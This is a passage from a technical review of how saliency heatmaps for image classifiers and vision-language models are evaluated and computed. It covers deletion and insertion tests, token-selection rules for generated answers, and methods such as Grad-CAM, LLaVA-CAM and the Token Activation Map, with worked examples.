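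Retraining also tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose a picture has two pixels and the correct label depends only on the first, but the original network uses the second. A faithful heatmap marks the second pixel. A network retrained without that pixel can still learn the label from the first, so the heatmap scores poorly. A method that marked the first pixel for every network would score perfectly, although its heatmap would contain no information about the original network.

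The same difficulty affects an experiment that Hooker and colleagues use to support retraining. They made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this supposedly worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the four informative features. However, all 16 features shared a source of noise. The fitted model could use the 12 other features to estimate that noise and subtract it, so it may have depended on them. Retraining shows which features are needed to predict the label, and these aren't always the features a given model uses.

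### Unfamiliar images

Deletion and insertion scores test the original network, the one being explained, but they test it on altered pictures unlike those it was trained on. The fall to 0.5% accuracy shows how serious this problem can be. Retraining recovered about five sixths of the lost accuracy, so most of the loss came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered pictures and the rest from missing information.

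A common answer is to fill the gaps with a blurred copy of the image. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) prefer blurring to random noise because it adds no sharp edges and keeps the pictures closer to ordinary photographs. Another is to compare each heatmap with a random ranking, since testing either one involves altered pictures.

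That comparison only partly removes the problem, because the amount of disruption depends on the shape of the heatmap. Scattered pixels create many more boundaries between sharp and blurred areas than one compact region does. Deleting the pixels highlighted by a scattered heatmap can therefore lower the classifier's confidence quickly, even if those pixels aren't the evidence it used.

This is also why scores change with the resolution of the mask. Khorram and colleagues observe that a network recognises features more easily in one connected region than in isolated pixels, which favours coarse heatmaps in the insertion test. In the deletion test, destroying a few well-chosen pixels can break a feature, which favours fine ones. The mask of Fong and Vedaldi shows both effects on ResNet-50:

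| Mask size | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0.2259 | 0.6003 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.1151 | 0.5559 |
| 224 × 224 | 0.0468 | 0.4962 |

Changing only the heatmap's resolution improves the deletion score almost fivefold, so comparing Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 heatmap with a full-resolution mask mixes the effects of method and resolution. The score also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, which may be why iGOS++ did worse than integrated gradients in one of the tests by Trędowicz and colleagues.

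### Methods graded on their own objective

iGOS++ optimises almost the same two quantities that the deletion and insertion tests measure, with the same kind of blur. When Khorram and colleagues optimised a mask for preservation instead of removal, the insertion score improved and the deletion score got worse, so the scores followed the objective.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents direct optimisation of the deletion and insertion scores as a strength of region search, which tests many combinations of image pieces. If these scores measured faithfulness, optimising them would be what users want. It is a fault only if a method can score well without finding the evidence, so the dispute is about adversarial masks, which change the score by exploiting quirks of the network.

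Khorram and colleagues accept that adversarial masks easily get near-perfect deletion scores, but argue that these masks usually do poorly on insertion. Insertion alone sometimes ranks irrelevant background above relevant regions, so they want readers to consider both scores.

Their evidence comes from the four photographs they altered to make VGG-19 predict a Persian cat. The insertion curve rose quickly on the originals, but on the altered versions it reached full confidence only when almost every pixel had been restored. They conclude that the insertion score is a good sign of whether a mask is adversarial.

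The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it used adversarial images, not adversarial masks. Since the alterations were spread over the whole picture, even a perfectly faithful heatmap would probably have a low insertion score. The experiment did not test whether a search can find an adversarial mask with a high insertion score. Zhang and McMillan's result suggests that it can, at least without a removal term or a smoothness penalty.

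Testing a heatmap on a network it was not optimised for gives more independent evidence. Jiang and colleagues made iGOS++ heatmaps for 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ran the insertion test on other networks. The heatmaps had 28 by 28 cells, the finest resolution at which iGOS++ worked consistently well across all the networks. They rescaled the scores so that 0 stood for a network's average confidence on fully blurred images and 1 for its confidence on the originals.

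Scores among the newer networks were around 0.8. A mask that exploited the quirks of one network would probably score lower on the others, although adversarial patterns sometimes transfer between networks. Low scores are harder to interpret. Heatmaps made for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, scored much lower on VGG-19 and the original ResNet-50, but Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the older networks using fewer features, not to faulty heatmaps.

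### Benchmarks on transformers and CLIP

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compared the same 11 methods on a convolutional network, a vision transformer and CLIP's image encoder. For six of them, the insertion score minus the deletion score on ImageNet was:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.080 |
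| Integrated gradients | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.230 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.241 | 0.322 | 0.242 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.481 | 0.264 | 0.293 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.443 | 0.343 | 0.329 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.387 | 0.136 |

The best method differs for each network. Grad-CAM did poorly on CLIP only because of its deletion score of 0.248, the worst of all 11 methods. Its insertion score of 0.384 was the second best, so a paper that reported only insertion would recommend it. Combining integrated gradients with SmoothGrad was the safest choice across the three networks.

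The benchmark also ranked the methods by six measures and averaged the ranks. On ResNet-50, Guided Backprop had the best average, although it fails the randomisation tests. Two of the six measures match each other for every method, so the average counts one result twice, but Guided Backprop would still come first without the duplicate. On the transformer and CLIP, Guided Backprop had exactly the same insertion and deletion scores as plain gradients, probably because its special rule applies only to ReLU, which these networks don't use.

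The test failed on some medical images. For a ResNet-50 trained on breast ultrasound scans, plain gradients had a high insertion score of 0.855, but their deletion score was also high, at 0.915. The classifier stayed confident whichever pixels were missing, so the insertion score was almost useless for judging the heatmap.

Gu and colleagues tested iGOS++ and other methods on two versions of CLIP and on ResNet-101. Region search did much better than all the methods that don't search. Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods and found that all of them scored higher on average with transformers than with convolutional networks. They suggest that transformers are easier to explain because every patch can use information from the whole image.

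### How networks combine evidence

Transformers also respond differently to missing pixels. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which randomly removing half the image left DeiT-S, a small transformer, with 70% accuracy but reduced ResNet-50 to 0.1%. To find out how networks cope with missing evidence, they divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient sets, which keep at least 90% of the original confidence when no smaller subset does. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the subsets that still kept at least half the confidence.

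| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Subsets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50 with modern training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

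Swin-T and DeiT-S tend to add up evidence from many patches, so removing one patch lowers their confidence only partly. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour compositional. The modern ResNet-50 needs fewer patches but has more alternative sets of patches that are each sufficient for its prediction, which they call disjunctive. VGG-19 and the original ResNet-50 fit this division less well, since they had fewer sufficient sets than either transformer.

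The main cause appears to be the type of normalisation rather than attention. The transformers and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation, which rescales activations across all the channels of a layer, while ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately. When Jiang and colleagues switched simplified versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T to batch normalisation, the number of subsets fell by almost 80%, from 3,090 to 673 for ConvNeXt-T and from 4,276 to 943 for Swin-T.

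These differences affect deletion and insertion scores even when the heatmap is correct. Suppose an image has four patches, two of which matter, and the heatmap ranks those two first. A disjunctive network that outputs 1 if either important patch is visible has an insertion score of 0.875 and a deletion score of 0.375. A compositional network that adds 0.5 for each important patch that is visible has scores of 0.75 and 0.25. The heatmap is equally good for both networks, but the first has the better insertion score and the second has the better deletion score. Insertion minus deletion is 0.5 for both.

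## Turning a generated answer into a score to explain

Fixed-answer scoring gives a probability for every token of a VLM's answer, and a researcher has to turn these probabilities into one target score. Different choices of target score can produce different heatmaps for the same answer.

### One token, an average or the whole sentence

The simplest target is a single token. In a caption containing "dog", for example, the log-probability of "dog" given the words before it has a gradient, just as a class score does. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, draw a separate map for each token in this way. The raw score, or logit, would also work, but as with classes, it doesn't reflect how likely the competing words are.

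An answer of 30 tokens then has 30 maps, and someone has to decide which ones matter. For some methods, the extra maps take almost no extra time. VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), builds one matrix of influences between tokens and reuses it for every generated token, so explaining the whole answer instead of one part raised the run time only from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds. Mask optimisation needs a new search for each target, because the search optimises the target score.

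Averaging the probabilities of all tokens gives one heatmap for the whole answer, but Xing and colleagues point out that many of those tokens have little to do with the image. For example, suppose a ten-token answer names Leonardo as a painter, and "Leonardo" is a single token. With the image, the name has a probability of 0.80 and the other nine tokens have 0.99 each. With a fully blurred image, the name falls to 0.05 and the others to 0.98. The average falls only from 0.971 to 0.887, although the name has become very unlikely.

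Tokens that never changed would do little harm, because they would add the same constant to the score of every masked image, which affects neither the gradient nor the ranking of regions. But small changes in many tokens can outweigh a large change in the name. Suppose hiding one region lowers "Leonardo" from 0.80 to 0.35, while hiding another lowers each of the other nine tokens from 0.99 to 0.93. The average falls by 0.045 in the first case and by 0.054 in the second, so the region that affects only the wording looks more important. Averaging also divides the effect of the name by ten, which weakens it relative to a size penalty of fixed strength.

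The joint log-probability is the logarithm of the whole answer's probability, computed by summing the logarithms of the token probabilities. It responds to proportional changes, which reverses the ranking of the two regions. Hiding the first lowers it by 0.83, and hiding the second lowers it by 0.56. Dividing it by the number of tokens only changes the scale, since the answer is fixed. However, a single token can dominate the sum, even if the image affects that token only through the way the sentence is phrased.

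One could also pick out keywords with a standard text tool and add up only their log-probabilities. Such a tool uses only the text, so it may keep a word that the model could have predicted without the picture.

### Selecting tokens by their log-likelihood ratio

Xing and colleagues select tokens by measuring how much each one depends on the image. They start with the log-likelihood ratio of the whole answer $a$, which compares its probability given the image $I$ with its probability given a fully blurred reference image $\tilde I$:

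$$\mathrm{LLR} = \log P(a \mid I, Q) - \log P(a \mid \tilde I, Q)$$

The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the ratio splits into one term per token:

$$\mathrm{LLR} = \sum_t \mathrm{LLR}_t, \qquad \mathrm{LLR}_t = \log \frac{P(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1};\, I, Q)}{P(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1};\, \tilde I, Q)}$$

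In the invented answer, "Leonardo" gets $\log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77$. The word "is", one of the other nine tokens, gets $\log(0.99/0.98) = 0.01$. "Leonardo" accounts for about 97% of the total of 2.86.

The rule keeps every token whose ratio exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, except the first token of the answer. The target score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the kept tokens:

$$\mathcal{K} = \{a_k : \mathrm{LLR}_k > \alpha,\ k \neq 1\}, \qquad f = \sum_{a_k \in \mathcal{K}} \log P(a_k \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1};\, I, Q)$$

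When a heatmap method masks the image, the masked image takes the place of $I$ in $f$, while the set of kept tokens stays the same. With $\alpha = 1$, a token would qualify only if blurring cut its probability to less than 37% of the original value. The paper gives no value for this threshold, which makes the selection hard to reproduce exactly. (The $\alpha = 0.2$ in its appendix is the decay rate of a penalty.)

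Xing and colleagues exclude the first token because it often determines the structure of the sentence. LLaVA-1.5 began its answer about the painting with "Yes" but its answer about the blurred version with "The", so a drop in the probability of "Yes" may reflect a different way of starting the sentence. If the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.60 to 0.01, its log ratio would be 4.09, higher than that of "Leonardo", and the heatmap would mostly explain the opening word.

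### Other measures of dependence

*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (Shen, Wu and Rajan, 2026) measures how much a token depends on the image by dividing the change in its probability by the larger of the two probabilities. A token counts as image-positive if the result is at least 0.25, image-negative if it is below −0.25, and image-invariant in between. This measure is an increasing function of the log-likelihood ratio, so the two rank tokens identically when given the same two images. A result of 0.25 corresponds to a log-likelihood ratio of 0.29.

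Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, use the plain change in probability in some of their tests. They call a token sensitive if masking the entire image changes its score by more than 0.2. This can select different tokens, as four invented cases show:

| Token | With image | Without image | Log-likelihood ratio | Relative change | Plain change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
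| "Leonardo" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| "is" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "smiling" | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.71 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| "old" | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

A ratio above 1 selects "Leonardo" and "smiling", while a plain change above 0.2 selects "Leonardo" and "old". The ratio favours words that the image made much more likely, even if they were still not very likely.

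All three measures consider only the token the model wrote. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the whole distribution over possible next tokens with and without the image. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but the only alternative is "cat" with the image and "car" without it. The log-likelihood ratio of "dog" is 0, while the divergence is half its maximum. The image affected the prediction but not the probability of "dog", the word a heatmap would explain, so the ratio seems better suited to choosing a target score.

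### What the selection leaves out

Shen, Wu and Rajan had a version of LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 photographs in detail, then measured the probabilities of the same tokens when the model was given a very noisy copy of each photograph. Most tokens' probabilities barely changed. In one description containing the words "Nintendo Wii console", only the first piece, "N", and the last word, "console", depended on the image.

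This supports the case against averaging, but it also shows a problem with selecting tokens. The image-invariant tokens included most of the objects the model named, both those in the photographs and those it had hallucinated. A selection rule could therefore drop many of the words a reader most wants explained. Part of the reason is probably that the earlier words stay in place. Once a description has mentioned a desk and a keyboard, "monitor" is a likely next object whatever the picture shows.

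The threshold also excludes image-negative tokens, which become more likely when the image is removed. In the full ratio, these tokens cancel some of the evidence from the others. If one token has a ratio of 2.77 and another has −2, the total is 0.77. Dropping the second makes the target easier to optimise, but someone investigating an error might want to understand why the model wrote that word despite contrary evidence in the image. According to Shen and colleagues, image-negative tokens are more often words for something other than objects.

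Sometimes no token passes the threshold. Xing and colleagues measured how much blurring the image lowered the probability of the whole answer on three sets of questions designed to require it. For LLaVA-1.5, the probability fell by less than 30% on 25.3% of the questions in MMVP, which uses pairs of images that CLIP fails to distinguish. The same happened on 7.5% of the questions in MMStar, which most VLMs get wrong without the image, and on 8.9% of those in CV-Bench, a larger set of questions about visual content.

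Even a larger fall doesn't mean that any one token depends strongly on the image. If each of 12 tokens keeps 97% of its probability, the probability of the whole answer still falls by 31%. Many small changes can therefore make a long answer look dependent on the image. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisation may not work for answers that hardly depend on the image, and suggest using other methods for those.

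### Does selection improve the heatmaps?

Xing and colleagues compared their rule with the joint probability and with keywords on LLaVA-1.5. They first turned multiple-choice questions into open ones by removing the answer choices, and kept only the questions for which the image made a clear difference to all three models they studied. That left 35% of the questions in MMVP, 47% in MMStar and 34% in CV-Bench.

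| Questions and test | Selected tokens | Joint probability | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, deletion | 0.366 | 0.403 | 0.367 |
| MMVP, insertion | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.809 |
| MMStar, deletion | 0.292 | 0.286 | 0.302 |
| MMStar, insertion | 0.953 | 0.906 | 0.931 |
| CV-Bench, deletion | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.402 |
| CV-Bench, insertion | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.899 |

The gains from selecting tokens are uneven. Keywords did almost as well as selected tokens on MMVP but clearly worse on CV-Bench insertion. The joint probability did about as well as selected tokens on CV-Bench and had a slightly better deletion score on MMStar. Selected tokens had the best insertion score minus deletion score on all three datasets, but their lead over the second-best target was only 0.003 on MMVP, 0.032 on MMStar and 0.005 on CV-Bench.

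The paper doesn't specify which score the researchers measured as they removed and restored pixels. If they measured every heatmap on the selected tokens, the test favours the heatmaps optimised for those tokens. If they measured each heatmap on its own target, the columns report different quantities, and a higher number may mean only that its target is easier to restore. The comparison also leaves out the average probability, which Xing and colleagues argue against most directly, and a version of the rule that keeps the first token.

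The choice of tokens affects the size of the measured differences. When Chen and colleagues tested their method on captions by LLaVA-1.5, insertion minus deletion was 0.14 over all tokens and 0.25 over the sensitive ones. Scoring every token can therefore make a good heatmap look closer to a random one than it is.

### Weights instead of a threshold

A threshold treats a token just above it very differently from one just below. The alternative is to weight each token's heatmap and combine them all. *DEX-AR* (2026) compares how sensitive each token is to the image and to the earlier text, and gives less weight to tokens that depend mostly on the earlier text. In "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", this should favour "woman", "floral" and "dress" over "the" and "is".

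Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, weights each token by the model's confidence in it, multiplied by a measure of how closely the token is connected to the question:

$$\beta_t = \frac{p_t\, a_t}{\sum_k p_k\, a_k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the token's probability and $a_t$ is its connection to the question. Neither factor measures dependence on the image. In the invented answer, confidence alone would give "is" slightly more weight than "Leonardo", so any greater weight on the name must come mainly from its connection to the question.

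Both weights improved the agreement between the heatmaps and the places where people had looked. On a scale where 0 means no relation, the full method scored 1.014, compared with 0.899 without the weight for connection to the question, 0.798 without the weight for confidence and 0.780 without either. This is evidence of plausibility, but the paper does not report the same comparison for deletion and insertion scores.

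Weighting by confidence can also hide errors. In one answer about dishes on a table, the model hallucinated noodles, and the low probability of that word reduced its influence on the combined heatmap. This makes the heatmap cleaner but less useful for finding out why the model mentioned noodles.

Shen argues against leaving out grammar words, since words such as "is" and "of" often produce clean and meaningful maps. But a clean map is weak evidence for keeping a word, because many methods rescale each heatmap before showing it. A token whose probability hardly depends on the picture can still have a sharp bright spot in its map.

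### When the probability rises and then falls

Chen and colleagues object to any rule that compares only the full image with a blank one. As one restores the picture region by region, a token's probability may rise and then fall again, so the two endpoints can be equal even though the token depends strongly on what is visible. Their method, EAGLE, first searches for an order in which to restore the regions. Its target for this search uses the sum of the probabilities of whichever tokens the user has chosen. Afterwards it gives each token an influence score:

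$$I_t = \sum_{r=1}^{N} \Big( p_t(r) - \min_{1 \le j \le N} p_t(j) \Big)$$

where $p_t(r)$ is the probability of token $t$ when the first $r$ of the $N$ regions are visible.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.30 on the blank image, then 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 as four regions are restored in turn. Its log-likelihood ratio is 0, so Xing and colleagues' rule would drop it. Its influence score is $0.40 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0 = 1.30$. A token that stays at 0.99 throughout scores 0 on both measures.

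The objection is sound in principle, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happens in VLM answers. The insertion score of 0.965 that Xing and colleagues report for CV-Bench is an indirect sign of it. On their scale, the blurred image scores 0 and the full image scores 1, so an average of 0.965 over the whole curve means that the target score either rose almost immediately or went above its full-image value for part of it. Chen and colleagues also rely on an endpoint comparison when they pick out sensitive tokens.

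The influence score has a blind spot of its own. It starts counting after the first region, so a token that jumps from 0.05 to 0.90 as soon as one region appears, and then stays there, gets a score of 0. Its log-likelihood ratio is 2.89. The supplement to the paper also describes a different calculation, which adds up how far each probability lies below the maximum instead of how far it lies above the minimum. The two versions can disagree about which token depends more on the image:

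| Probability as four regions appear | Sum above the minimum | Sum below the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The influence score can't replace the selection rule in mask optimisation, because calculating it requires the regions to be ranked already. Chen and colleagues see no need to select tokens beforehand, arguing that including tokens driven by the language prior doesn't affect the heatmap. This is true for tokens whose probability stays constant, but summing probabilities ranks regions in the same order as averaging them, so small changes in many tokens can still outweigh a large change in one.

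### Yes-or-no questions

Excluding the first token causes a problem on POPE, a common benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in the picture, and on RePOPE, a version with corrected labels. The answer is "Yes" or "No", so the first token contains the whole decision. If the model writes nothing else, the selection rule has nothing useful left to select. If the model adds an explanation, the rule can select words only from that explanation, and their probabilities are already conditional on the "Yes" or "No".

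Chen and colleagues therefore explain the first token on RePOPE and consider only the words "Yes" and "No", which makes the VLM behave like a two-class classifier. They study questions the model got wrong and use the correct answer as the target. If the model wrote "Yes" when the answer was "No", they look for the regions that would support "No". Gu and colleagues follow the same procedure and define the target as the probability of the first token.

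Both groups use iGOS++ as a baseline on these benchmarks, but it is unclear how they set its target. Chen and colleagues cite the version adapted by Xing and colleagues, which includes the selection rule, but don't explain how they handled the excluded token. Gu and colleagues cite the original iGOS++, which has no rule for selecting tokens, and their main text doesn't describe how they applied it to a written answer.

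Both groups probably gave iGOS++ the probability of "Yes" or "No" directly. Its scores on POPE and RePOPE would then test the mask search without the token selection. If they kept the token selection rule, they optimised iGOS++ for different words from the ones they scored it on, and a poor result would be weak evidence about the search.

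## Activation and gradient maps for generated tokens

Explaining a target score with gradients requires a layer whose features still correspond to places in the image and still affect the score. The last convolutional layer meets both conditions in classifiers and early captioning models. In the final layer of a modern VLM, the features that correspond to places in the image no longer affect the score, so researchers have had to adapt class activation mapping and Grad-CAM.

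### Captions from a convolutional network

*Grad-CAM* also explains a captioning model, in which VGG-16 converts the picture into features and a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one word at a time, writes a caption from them. All the visual information in the caption has to pass through VGG-16's last convolutional layer. *Grad-CAM* therefore takes the log-probability of the whole caption as the target score, computes its gradient at that layer and weights the feature maps as it would for a classifier.

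One heatmap highlighted every kite and person in a picture, even though they were small. Another, for a different picture, highlighted a man and a pizza but not a nearby woman, whom the caption didn't mention. Because this method draws one map per caption, it can't show which region supported which word.

The researchers also took captions from DenseCap, a model that draws boxes around parts of a picture and describes each one. When they used these captions as targets for the first model, its heatmaps matched the boxes, even though it had never been trained on boxes or regions.

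The paper's question-answering models choose from a fixed list of about 1,000 answers, so they are classifiers that take a question as a second input. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap for "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, the one for "yellow" covered its yellow cap, and the one for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. A method that only outlined objects would have produced the same map for all three answers.

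The researchers compared the heatmaps for 1,374 question-picture pairs with records of where people had looked to find the answer. The rank correlation was 0.136, compared with 0 for random maps. This is weak agreement, though the researchers called the model surprisingly good at finding the relevant regions. Agreement with people tests the heatmaps' plausibility.

### Where the gradient disappears

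The decoder-only model, the most common type of VLM today, puts the visual tokens, the question and the answer so far into one sequence and passes it through a stack of layers. It has no separate text network that receives finished image features. In each layer, an attention step first gives every position a weighted mixture of features from other positions, usually only earlier ones. A small network then transforms the features at each position separately.

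After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the features at the last position alone, as *DEX-AR* sets out. It multiplies them by a set of output weights for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z_v = w_v \cdot h^L_{\text{last}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $w_v$ its output weights and $h^L_{\text{last}}$ the features at the last position after layer $L$, the final one. The features at the visual positions don't appear in this formula. For every visual token $j$, the gradient is therefore exactly zero:

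$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial h^L_j} = 0$$

Suppose each position has one feature. A visual token enters the last layer with the value 2, and the last position enters with the value 1. The attention step adds half of the visual value to the last position, which becomes $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. If the word's output weight is 3, its logit is 6. Raising the visual value by 1 before the layer would raise the logit by 1.5, but raising it after the layer would not affect the logit, because no attention step remains to carry the change to the last position.

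Grad-CAM therefore produces a blank map if one applies it after the last layer, the natural counterpart of a classifier's last convolutional layer. One solution is to take the features, or the attention weights themselves, from an earlier point in the network. The other is to do without a gradient at the visual positions and apply the word's output weights to them directly:

$$A_v(j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_v \cdot h^L_j\big)$$

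The Token Activation Map (TAM), a method by Li and colleagues, starts with a raw map that gives each visual token the logit that the word being explained would have if the model predicted the next token from that position.

In their supplement, Li and colleagues treat class activation mapping and Grad-CAM as equivalent in this setting, which seems to contradict the zero gradient. They reason that the gradient of a word's logit is its output weights, $w_v$. That is correct at the last position, where the model computes the logit, but at the visual positions Grad-CAM's formula would average gradients that are all zero. The two methods agree only if one takes the gradient from the last position and applies it to the visual tokens.

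Unlike the original class activation map, this map doesn't divide the score among image positions, because the generated token's logit doesn't depend on the final features at those positions.

The raw map may not depend on the answer. If the image comes before the question and each position attends only to earlier ones, the features at the visual positions are the same whatever text follows. The raw map for "fork" then depends only on the picture and the word, so it would be the same if the model had never written "fork". It shows where the features resemble those that predict the word, but these may not be the positions the model used to generate it.

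### LLaVA-CAM

Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024), in *From Redundancy to Relevance*, took the other route and computed gradients at earlier points in the network. They wanted to know in which layers the visual tokens influence the answer, which they call information flow. Their method, LLaVA-CAM, adds up the scores of all the tokens in the answer, takes the gradient of this sum at a chosen layer, and combines the feature channels at the visual positions:

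$$z = \sum_i z_i, \qquad H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens, which form a 24 by 24 grid. The method adds random noise to several copies of the image, repeats the calculation for each copy, and averages the heatmaps.

LLaVA-CAM follows the design of Smooth Grad-CAM++, except that it averages finished heatmaps instead of derivatives. The paper gives no formula for the weights $\alpha_k$, and it describes the token scores as probabilities in one sentence and logits in the next. Anyone who uses the method as a baseline has to rely on the published code or fill in these details. The sum also includes every grammar word in the answer, so it has the same weakness as averaging over all tokens.

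Within each layer, Zhang and colleagues take the features just after the attention step, once the model has rescaled them to a standard range. They chose this point because it gave the clearest heatmaps, and clarity is a criterion of plausibility.

#### Which layers use the picture

On a question about a food web, the heatmaps for LLaVA-1.5 focused on the relevant organism in the early layers and spread out in later ones. On simpler questions, such as whether a picture contains a horse, they stayed on the object for more layers. Zhang and colleagues use the term "cliff layer" for the layer from which the visual tokens stop contributing. The attention weights are consistent with this, since the visual tokens made up most of the input but received less than 2% of the attention after the third layer.

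Zhang and colleagues then tested the idea by removing all the visual tokens from the cliff layer onwards. This is better evidence than the heatmaps because it changes what the model can use. For LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, the results were:

| Task | Cliff layer | Score with all tokens | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science questions, accuracy) | 12 | 65.00 | 66.48 |
| TextVQA (reading text in pictures, accuracy) | 18 | 59.34 | 60.02 |
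| POPE (is an object present, accuracy) | 22 or 24 | 84.70 | 85.51 |
| Captions (hallucinated objects, lower is better) | about 30 | 13.80 | 13.80 |

The paper gives both 22 and 24 for POPE. Five other VLMs also did about as well or slightly better without their visual tokens in the deep layers. The small improvements mean little, because the researchers chose the layer where removal did no harm. The main result, that the image information the model uses has already moved to the text positions by the cliff layer, is more reliable.

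The choice of layer therefore matters for heatmaps. Past the cliff layer, the features at the visual positions hardly affect the answer, so a heatmap from there explains very little. It may still look bright, because LLaVA-CAM divides each heatmap by its maximum, so a map of tiny values looks as bright as a map of large ones. The best layer also depends on the task, so a layer that suits captions could be too deep for science questions.

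Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cliff comes earlier for ScienceQA because complex questions leave more reasoning for the later layers. A simpler possible explanation is that many ScienceQA questions don't need the picture, so removing the visual tokens early would do little harm however the model reasons. In one test, the language model reached 47.5% accuracy with no visual tokens in any layer, since some questions, such as one about the capital of Nebraska, can be answered without the picture.

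They also report that many visual features contribute again at layer 32, and suggest that the model uses the image again before it answers. The heatmap is doubtful evidence for this, because layer 32 is the last layer and LLaVA-CAM takes its features after the attention step, when information can no longer pass from the visual positions to the answer. The gradient of the answer's logits should therefore be zero at those positions, and the map should be blank. A nonzero map must come from another point in the layer, or from a target that includes predictions made at the visual positions.

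Attention to the visual tokens rose in layer 32, which is better support for the idea. But the models did just as well when this layer had no visual tokens to attend to, so any renewed use of the image there made little difference to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call the suggestion speculative.

### Token Activation Map

TAM starts from the raw map of output weights and tries to remove two faults. The first is that a word's map can also highlight parts of the image that match other words. When Li and colleagues drew the raw map for "fork" in a caption by Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open VLM, it also highlighted the plate, which the caption had already mentioned. They argue that earlier words interfere with the maps of later ones.

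A likely cause of the overlap is that related words have similar output weights, so features that favour "plate" also favour "fork" to some extent. The earlier word cannot have caused the overlap, because writing "plate" doesn't change the features at the visual positions.

Li and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation equally well. When they paired maps at random, the maps of more closely related words differed less, with a correlation of −0.16. The correlation was −0.36 when they paired each word with its most related word. Related words may also have similar maps because the things they describe are often in the same place.

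#### Subtracting the other words

Whatever its cause, the shared heat can be estimated from the maps of the earlier words. TAM draws a raw map $A_k$ for every earlier token, including those in the question, and averages these maps with weights $r_k$ that reflect how strongly each token is related to the current word:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k r_k A_k}{\sum_k r_k}$$

The weights are computed in the same way as the raw map, but over text positions instead of visual ones. An earlier token identical to the current one gets a weight of zero, so that the first mention of "fork" doesn't erase the map for the second.

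TAM then subtracts as much of $E$ as best fits the raw map $A$. It chooses the scale $s$ by least squares, which means minimising the sum of squared differences between $A$ and $sE$. The solution is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j A(j)\,E(j)}{\sum_j E(j)^2}$$

Suppose there are four visual tokens and "plate" is the only related word. The map for "plate" is (4, 2, 0, 0), and the raw map for "fork" is (2, 1, 3, 0). Then $s = (8 + 2)/(16 + 4) = 0.5$, and subtracting half the plate map leaves (0, 0, 3, 0). This removes the values on the plate and leaves the third token, where the fork is, unchanged.

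However, the same numbers could come from an image of a fork lying across the plate, with real evidence for "fork" in all three places. The subtraction would then remove two thirds of the area containing that evidence, because it can't distinguish heat the two words share from objects that share a location. The result also depends on word order, since the method subtracts the plate's heat from the fork map in "a plate and a fork" and does the reverse in "a fork and a plate".

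Li and colleagues call this step estimated causal inference, and they checked it with a placebo test. They replaced the map for the current word with the map for a random earlier word, and the overlap with the named object fell to 6.2%, less than a quarter of its usual value. This confirms that the maps are specific to their words, but it doesn't show that the subtraction isolates what caused the model to write a word, because the procedure never changes the image or the text.

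#### Removing isolated spots

The second fault is noise, which appears as isolated bright cells. TAM slides a 3 by 3 window across the map and sorts the nine values in it. It then takes a weighted average in which the middle value counts most and the highest and lowest count least. The more the values vary relative to their mean, the more evenly TAM spreads the weights.

If eight cells have the value 1 and one has the value 9, a plain average gives 1.89, so the bright spot is blurred but still visible. The median is 1, and TAM's filter, with weights that add up to 1, gives 1.03. Unlike the median, the filter gives some weight to values close to the middle, so weak responses are less likely to vanish.

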